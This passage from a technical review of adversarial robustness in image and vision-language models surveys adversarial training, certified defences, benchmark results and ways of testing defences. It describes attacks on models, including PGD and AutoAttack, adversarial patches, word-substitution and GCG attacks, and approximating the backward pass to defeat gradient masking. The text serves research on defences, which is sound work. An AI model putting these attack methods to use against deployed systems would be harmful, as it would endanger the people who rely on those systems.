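In each dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the budget, so no image can be within the budget of two classes. In Restricted ImageNet, the distance is also more than twice 0.062, the budget that Mahmood and colleagues used on ImageNet.

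A robust classifier exists if different classes are at least $2r$ apart. It computes the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. Each example is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier still chooses correctly. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

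Building this classifier would require every possible image of every class, but a developer has only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training photograph of a dog than to any training photograph of a cat. The proof therefore shows that the task is possible in principle, but not that it can be learned from the available images. Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that learning is the hard part. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network kept about 93% accuracy under PGD on its training images, but only 43.5% on new ones.

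Their reply does answer Tsipras and colleagues on one point, which is that the theorem doesn't apply to data with well-separated classes. The classes in the Gaussian example overlap, because $x_1$ is sometimes wrong and a Gaussian feature can take any value. The loss of accuracy that usually comes with defences may therefore reflect current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that current models may get their accuracy from fragile features even where a perfect classifier exists. The two groups disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy, but in both accounts ordinary training can produce a network that is accurate and easy to fool.

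### How sharply attention can respond

Transformers have a further possible weakness, in that no single number limits how sharply dot-product attention can respond to a change in its input. Take three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 0, $c$ and $-c$, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. The attention output for the first token is 0. If that token moves slightly, its output changes at a rate of

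$$\frac{2c^2+1}{3}$$

The rate is 1 when $c$ is 1, 67 when $c$ is 10, and 6,667 when $c$ is 100. Moving the token changes the attention weights, and this affects the output more when the other tokens are farther apart. By contrast, a convolution followed by a standard activation function can enlarge a change by at most a fixed factor, whatever the input.

Tokens in a trained Transformer can't grow without limit, because pixel values are bounded and most designs rescale each token's vector before attention. The bound that Castin and colleagues proved on attention's sensitivity for tokens of limited size therefore applies. Attention can still be very sensitive within that bound, and Lovisotto and colleagues showed how an adversarial patch exploits this sensitivity.

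Transformers lack a limit on how much they can amplify a small change to their input, but this can't be the main reason that accurate models are fragile. Convolutional networks have such a limit, and PGD reduces their accuracy to zero just as easily. The limit can be too large to help. If each of ten layers can multiply a change by 10, the whole network can multiply it by ten billion.

A developer can also design a network whose outputs never change by more than the input does, which makes it easy to prove how much perturbation a prediction can withstand. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) examines such networks, which generalise poorly to new images, and concludes that the amount of training data is very important for robustness. This is consistent with the gap between training and test images that Yang and colleagues found.

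### Robustness that arrives late in training

A network's accuracy can level off while its robustness is still changing. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reported that accuracy under PGD attack often rose long after accuracy on the training and test sets had stopped improving, an effect it called delayed robustness. If so, two checkpoints from the same training run could have the same benchmark score but very different accuracy under attack.

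They explain the delay through the network's geometry. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into many small regions and is exactly linear within each one. At a border between regions, some unit switches on or off. Late in training, the borders move away from the training images and towards the boundaries between classes.

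Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, connect this movement to massive activations, which are a few entries in a network's internal vectors that grow thousands of times larger than the rest. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from an internal vector $x$ to the unit's border is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

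A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no bias switches at a boundary that lies 0.2 from the vector (1, −0.5). If the vector's first entry grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6, and a small perturbation can no longer switch the unit. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the large entry carries over to later layers and has the same effect there.

In the November 2026 study, massive activations appeared at about the same time as robustness in vision Transformers, a ResNet and small language models. To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero and, for comparison, did the same with equally many random ones. They then counted how many predictions stayed the same under attack, whether or not they had been correct:

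| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision Transformer | None | 71.88% | 39.84% |
| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% |
| Small GPT, trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% |
| | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% |
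| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% |

The effect on the GPT is large, but its accuracy without any attack also fell by more than half, so the loss of robustness could be a symptom of general damage. A better comparison would be to damage the model in some other way until its accuracy was equally low, and then attack it. The vision Transformer gives somewhat cleaner evidence because it lost less accuracy, yet the number of its predictions that stayed the same under attack still fell by nearly half.

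The theory is incomplete too, because it leaves out attention and normalisation and shows only that the borders between linear regions are far away. Robustness also requires the network's output to change slowly within the region. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s has no such borders, yet FGSM fooled it almost every time.

Some of the delayed rise in robustness may appear only because the attack is weak. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits and reproduced the late rise under PGD. The network's accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack+, a more thorough version of AutoAttack. High confidence might explain part of the difference, since long training can make a network more confident and PGD with cross-entropy works poorly on very confident networks.

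Fahradyan and colleagues still saw the late rise in robustness when they used AutoAttack, but they ran its gradient attacks for only ten steps instead of the usual 100. Their attacks on language models also changed the embeddings directly, which an attacker who can only submit text cannot do. The rise is probably real at small budgets in some networks, but its size is uncertain.

### Larger models and visible alterations

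Larger models and training sets have helped raise benchmark scores, so they might also increase resistance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It used visible alterations that leave the object recognisable, such as coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and artistic renditions. None of these required gradients or any other access to the model.

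On average, a tenfold increase in training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap. On the line fitted to training data alone, the success rate falls only from about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest, which is 18,000 times bigger.

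The choice of training images seems to matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it. Training on altered images helped only narrowly. ResNet-50s trained to handle some masks also handled new mask shapes, but not new colours.

Six people classified images overlaid with one of the most effective masks and averaged above 93% at every level of difficulty. They had only ten distinct classes to choose from and no time limit. Several models, restricted to the same ten classes, did much worse even when the mask was faintest.

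These alterations were not optimised against a particular model, so the results measure tolerance of unusual images more than worst-case robustness. The attacks in this study had an average success rate of 27.9% against CLIP and similar models, whereas AutoAttack fools CLIP completely with faint perturbations. An improvement from scale on unoptimised alterations therefore does not establish an improvement against optimised attacks.

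### One correct answer and sixteen

The gap between average and worst-case performance appears even without an attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 simple questions about text and images, grouped into 136 families of one original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these runs to calculate the average accuracy on a single try and the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

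The last column shows what that chance would be if each answer had the same, independent probability of being wrong:

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

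Every model scored lower on consistency, which requires all 16 answers to be correct, than on single-try accuracy, and the gap varied widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single-try accuracy and by 29.4 points on consistency. The five best models averaged 85.8% on consistency.

All the models were more consistent across runs than they would have been if their errors were independent, which means that their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about 2% of the questions on nearly every run. This clustering benefits ordinary users, because most of them never ask those questions, but it also helps attackers, because a model that fails a question once will probably fail it again.

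Nobody adapted the questions to the models in the table, so this test is much milder than an attack. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, which probably makes the gaps larger than on everyday questions. People got 90.8% of the original questions right in one unaided try, but nobody asked them to answer the variants or repeat the test, so there is no human figure for consistency.

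### Whether worst cases matter if nobody looks for them

Yang and colleagues object on practical grounds to giving up accuracy for robustness. Nearly all the street signs a self-driving car encounters are ordinary, so its designer may reasonably prefer the model that is most accurate on those.

When attacks are rare, a model can fail on every hostile input with little effect on its overall error rate. A model that gets 1% of ordinary inputs and all hostile inputs wrong has an overall error rate of 1.01% if one input in 10,000 is hostile. The rate rises to 10.9% if one input in ten is hostile, as may happen with a spam filter.

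Vulnerability to attack is also weak evidence that a model will perform badly on ordinary inputs. Mondal and Jagtap cite a test in which vision Transformers correctly classified 28.1% of the difficult natural photographs in ImageNet-A, while comparable BiT models classified 6.5% correctly. Yet the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero when Mahmood and colleagues attacked them with APGD. A developer who expects no attackers learns more from tests on unusual photographs, or from repeated questions like those of Kelly and colleagues, than from PGD attacks.

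The share of hostile inputs depends on what an attacker can gain and how much effort an attack takes, so a model that is easy to fool attracts more attempts. An average over all inputs also hides the harm to the people affected by an error. Misreading one altered sign in 10,000 hardly changes a car's error rate, but it can cause a crash.

Searching for errors now takes few resources as well. M-Attack-V2, for example, runs on a consumer graphics card without access to the model it targets. Once someone has found a universal trigger or printed a working adversarial patch, others can reuse it without any further search, even if they could never have found it themselves.

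## Training for robustness and testing whether it worked

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against its own current weights. It looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation in the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

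The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack them using the model's current weights.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels.
3. Update the weights to lower that loss, then attack the next batch with the new weights.

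Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with a three-step attack takes about four times as much compute as standard training, and training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) cites an overall range of 3 to 30 times.

AdvXL avoids most of this computation by training in two stages. The long first stage uses one-step attacks and images of 112 by 112 pixels, so a ViT-B/16 processes 49 patches per image instead of 196. The short second stage uses three-step attacks and full-size images. Using small images in the first stage cut training computation to a quarter, but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, accuracy under PGD was only 39.3%.

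### What vision Transformers need

Adversarial training worked poorly on vision Transformers until researchers changed the training recipe. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) started from pretrained weights, which let them use heavy data augmentation and train for longer. They also used a convolutional stem, a few convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually, in place of the single projection that turns each image patch into an embedding. With an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255, the stem raised the clean accuracy of a small vision Transformer, ViT-S, from 69.2% to 72.5% and its robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1%.

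On small datasets, the main obstacle is a lack of images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-B/2, which splits each CIFAR-10 image into 2×2-pixel patches. Trained only on the original images, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under PGD. When a diffusion model supplied 90% of the training images, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

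The optimiser also mattered. ViT-B/2 reached a clean accuracy of only 75.1% with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for convolutional networks, but 94.4% with Lion, a newer optimiser. Switching to Lion hardly changed the results of a WideResNet, a wide version of ResNet. Some early attempts to train robust vision Transformers may therefore have failed because they used training settings suited to convolutional networks.

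Wu and colleagues used a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

$$L(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta\,\max_\delta\, \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises differences, measured by KL divergence, between the predicted probabilities for the unaltered and perturbed images. A larger $\beta$ should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, but raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.2% to 70.7%.

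### The best results so far

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet models on 1,000 images with an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
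| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The two largest models, one convolutional and one a Transformer, did best. We can't infer much about architecture from the gap between ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, because the ResNet had shorter training and weaker augmentation. *EasyRobust* reports 43.0% under AutoAttack for its own ViT-B/16 at the same budget, so a different recipe and test set can shift the result for one architecture by almost seven points.

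In 2024, AdvXL reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, using a vision Transformer with about a billion parameters trained on more than a billion captioned images. This result is missing from the RobustBench leaderboard. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) listed the leaderboard's top ImageNet entry at 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, and the leaderboard's newest models dated from 2024.

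For CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8/255. The first three rows below come from RobustBench as of April 2026, and the last two from Wu and colleagues:

| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| XCiT-L12, a Transformer | 2022 | 91.7% | 57.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2025 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
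| ViT-L/2 | 2025 | 95.8% | 74.9% |

The Transformers' lead over WideResNets is small. With the same 50 million generated images and 2,000 passes, ViT-L/2 reached 72.2%, ViT-B/2 71.3% and WideResNet-70-16 70.7%. ViT-L/2's further gain came from training for 10,000 passes. At the reported speed, and assuming 50,000 images per pass, that takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 had 82.5% clean accuracy but only 44.1% robust accuracy.

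Even the best robust models lose some clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The true loss may be larger, because many of the ordinary models were trained with older recipes and without generated images.

### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training teaches a model to answer correctly only on inputs perturbed within one budget. Singh and colleagues trained models against $L_\infty$ perturbations, then also tested them against $L_2$ and $L_1$ perturbations. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of all absolute changes, so an $L_1$ budget allows large changes to a few pixels.

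| Model | $L_\infty$ (trained) | $L_2$ | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The stem helped far more against unfamiliar perturbations than against the one used in training. Scale also helps against unfamiliar perturbations. AdvXL improved on the best earlier $L_\infty$-trained models by about 14 points under $L_2$ attacks and 13 under $L_1$ attacks.

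Adversarial patches are also outside the budget, so the small DeiT that Fu and colleagues trained against faint perturbations was still easy to fool with Patch-Fool. Training on natural corruption can be just as narrow. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, training on blurred images raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but barely changed its accuracy on noisy ones.

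Robust models can also disagree with people about images far from the training data. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched an individual person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

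The average had to be 50%, because any label a person chose matched exactly one of the two models. The more useful finding is that no model did clearly better than the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to create the pictures. Their labels matched participants' labels 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

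### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Training a whole vision-language model adversarially would be very expensive, so researchers usually fine-tune only its image encoder. A method called TeCoA trains CLIP to match altered images with the correct class descriptions. FARE needs no labels. It keeps the vector of an altered image close to the one that the original encoder $f_0$ gave the unaltered image:

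$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2\right]$$

Because the new vectors stay close to the old ones, a language model trained with the original encoder can use the new encoder without retraining.

This fine-tuning still reduces clean accuracy, and Nie and colleagues trace part of the loss to the deeper layers. They tested their mixtures of CLIP and FARE layers on Flowers102, which was not used to train FARE. Both clean and robust accuracy fell as more of the deep layers came from FARE. The deep layers had apparently adapted too closely to ImageNet, the fine-tuning data.

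R-Adapt is an alternative that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the image slightly and inserts a fixed pattern into the first attention block. This imitates FARE, whose first attention block produces almost the same output for any image. That block's outputs for a plain white image and for random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in CLIP. Averaged over 16 datasets, R-Adapt had 10.8 points higher clean accuracy and 4.4 points higher robust accuracy than FARE. It used about 2,000 training images, compared with FARE's 1.28 million.

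None of this protects the text encoder, which AdvXL also kept frozen, so a misspelled caption can move the text vector as far as before. The FARE objective would also work for text if its inner maximum ranged over character edits instead of pixel changes, but finding the worst edit would require a discrete search.

### Adversarial training for text classifiers

Searching for word substitutions that fool the model makes adversarial training on text slow. TextFooler needed 166 queries for an average film-review sentence, so attacking 10,000 training sentences once would take about 1.7 million forward passes, and the developer would have to repeat the attacks as the model's weights change.

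Running PGD on the embeddings takes less compute, but a small budget around one token's embedding contains no other token. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the nearest alternative was 0.51 away, so training with a radius of 0.1 would cover no word swap. The training may still help by making the model's output change more slowly as the embeddings change.

Developers can also train on discrete edits directly. Hauser and colleagues did this with data augmentation, and He and colleagues trained on GCG examples. Both methods lowered attack success rates, but neither stopped the attacks.

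### What a guarantee states

A certified defence proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a particular input. That answer may still be wrong, so researchers report verified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the answer is both correct and proven not to change. Verified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation within the budget, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

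One way to prove robustness is to bound how fast the network's output can change. If a perturbation of $L_2$ size $r$ can move the logit vector by at most $Kr$, the difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt{2}Kr$. The prediction therefore cannot change if the highest logit leads every other by more than that. With $K=1$ and a radius of 36/255, a lead of 0.2 is enough.

Standard self-attention has no such limit for unrestricted inputs. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, therefore built a model that shifts some of its channels instead of using attention. They list these results for CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ radius of 36/255:

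| Model | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CertViT, with a modified form of attention | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| LipShiFT, without attention | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| CHORD LiResNet, convolutional | 87.0% | 78.1% |

LipShiFT is much easier to certify than CertViT, but its result is weak evidence about models with attention. The budget is also tiny. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it lets each colour value change by about 0.65 of a brightness step. The usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ distance about twelve times as large.

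Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, works with any classifier, including a standard vision Transformer, because it uses only the classifier's answers. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has a probability of at least $p$ under it, with $p$ above one half, no perturbation smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in $L_2$ distance can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, that allows an even change of only a fifth of a brightness step.

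The radius grows only slowly with the number of noisy copies, because $p$ has to be estimated from them. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.95. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to classify.

Masking limits how many of a model's votes an adversarial patch can change. Suppose a model classifies 224 copies of a picture, each showing only a different vertical band 19 pixels wide, with bands allowed to wrap around the edge. An adversarial patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. Each affected copy can move one vote from the leading class to another, so a lead of more than 100 votes guarantees that the patch cannot change the answer. A vision Transformer can skip the hidden image patches, so classifying the copies takes less computation. The guarantee holds for any content in the adversarial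 patch, but not for a larger patch or several patches that affect more bands.

A similar vote works for word replacements. Suppose a model sees five randomly chosen words from a 20-word review, many times over. If an attacker replaces $d$ words, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

$$\binom{20-d}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5}$$

This is 75% for one replaced word, 55% for two and 40% for three. With two classes, the winning label therefore needs more than 75% of the votes to withstand one replacement and about 95% to withstand two. No majority can guarantee the answer after three replacements. As with smoothing, the model must estimate these shares from samples.

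Unless the certificate is limited to a list of allowed substitutions, it also covers substitutions that reverse the meaning of the text, so the answer it guarantees for the altered text may be wrong.

### Which attack was the gain measured against?

Most robust models have no certificate, so their robustness figures depend on the attack. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (Sadik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three models learned to tell five skin conditions apart:

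| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD before adversarial training | PGD after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.4% | 27.6% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| VGG16, convolutional | 84.0% | 54.4% | 82.6% |

The attack in the skin-disease study was probably mild. The undefended ResNet-50 kept 70.0% accuracy, whereas in tests by Benz and colleagues, PGD with a budget of one brightness step fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 almost every time. The skin-disease study also does not state $\varepsilon$, and it used only PGD on a small dataset. The ViT's recovery may therefore be less remarkable than it looks next to CIFAR-10, where the best model still loses about 21 points under attack.

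It is also unclear whether Sadik and colleagues attacked the newly trained models or reused images made against the old ones. Reused images would test only how well the old perturbations transfer to the new models. The 90.0% shows that training helped against these images, but the model's accuracy under AutoAttack could be very different.

Even a strong attack can fail if a defence masks gradients, which means making them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, the model might round pixel values internally. A tiny change leaves the rounded value constant, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move, although a larger change would still cause an error.

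A defence may be masking gradients if a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or an attack with an unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to zero. Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works, so researchers also need adaptive attacks, which are designed against that specific defence. If a defence uses rounding, for example, an attacker can run the model normally but compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, which is a simple form of backward pass differentiable approximation.

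AutoAttack became the standard because it needs no tuning and had exposed many overestimates. RobustBench uses it for every entry and restricts defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation for each input, since these often only make gradient attacks harder. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which have reversed several apparent gains. The next table shows robust accuracy for networks before and after their developers added a component, using figures from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list and its CIFAR-100 list:

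| Added component and network | Before | After, AutoAttack | After, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

MeanSparse blocks small variations of a network's internal values around their averages, which also blocks part of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, APGD got around this by approximating the backward pass. Adversarial examples transferred from the original network were enough to fool the network with the neural ODE block, which passes data through a differential equation. In all four cases, the modified network scored better than the original under AutoAttack but was less robust to the strongest known attack. The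 top ImageNet entry in Bunzel's list also uses MeanSparse, so its AutoAttack score of 62.1% may be too high.

### Ranking models without attacking them

AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one Swin-L on 1,000 images in experiments by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*. Their alternative, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), generates no adversarial examples. It assumes that a robust model's gradient follows the outlines in an image, while a fragile model's gradient looks more fragmented. The score works like this:

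1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an image once, using the model's own answer if the image has no label.
2. Reduce the gradient to its signs and convert the result to a grey picture.
3. Smooth this picture and the original image, then mark the strongest edges in each.
4. Measure how well the two sets of edges overlap, and average the score over a few images.

One measure of overlap between edge maps $A$ and $B$ is $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$. If each map has 1,000 edge pixels and they share 400, the score is 0.4.

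Wang, Luo and colleagues tested 38 systems in four groups. For each pair within a group, they checked whether SGA and a 50-step PGD attack agreed on which model was more robust. With ten unlabelled public images per test, average agreement was 83.72%, where random ordering would give 50%:

| Group | Models | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, $L_2$ attacks | 13 | 96.4% |
| Image classifiers, $L_\infty$ attacks | 14 | 87.0% |
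| Vision-language classifiers | 7 | 78.5% |
| Vision-language models that answer questions | 5 | 73.1% |

The overall average overstates how well the method works, because 12 of the 13 models in the first group are ResNets. The method did worse on newer kinds of model, for which a test that takes little compute would be most useful. It also ranked pairs of plain vision Transformers less reliably than pairs of ResNets, ConvNeXts or Swins, though some of these comparisons involved only two or three models. The rankings differed persistently for one adversarially fine-tuned CLIP model, which PGD ranked first of seven and SGA usually ranked fifth.

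Shuffling the gradient's positions lowered average agreement to 62.1%, so the arrangement of the gradient carries information about robustness. Agreement also depends on which of 4,608 combinations of settings SGA uses. Without known rankings to guide it, SGA picks the combination that spreads the models' scores furthest apart. Using the correct ranking to choose the best combination would raise agreement to 97.8%, but SGA is meant for cases where that ranking is unknown.

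SGA scored all 14 classifiers in the second group in about 18 seconds, partly because it used ten images instead of 1,000. This speed makes it useful for choosing which models to attack first. However, it ranks models only within a comparable group, and it does not measure robust accuracy or guarantee robustness. It also requires access to gradients, so a defence that masks them could distort its score.
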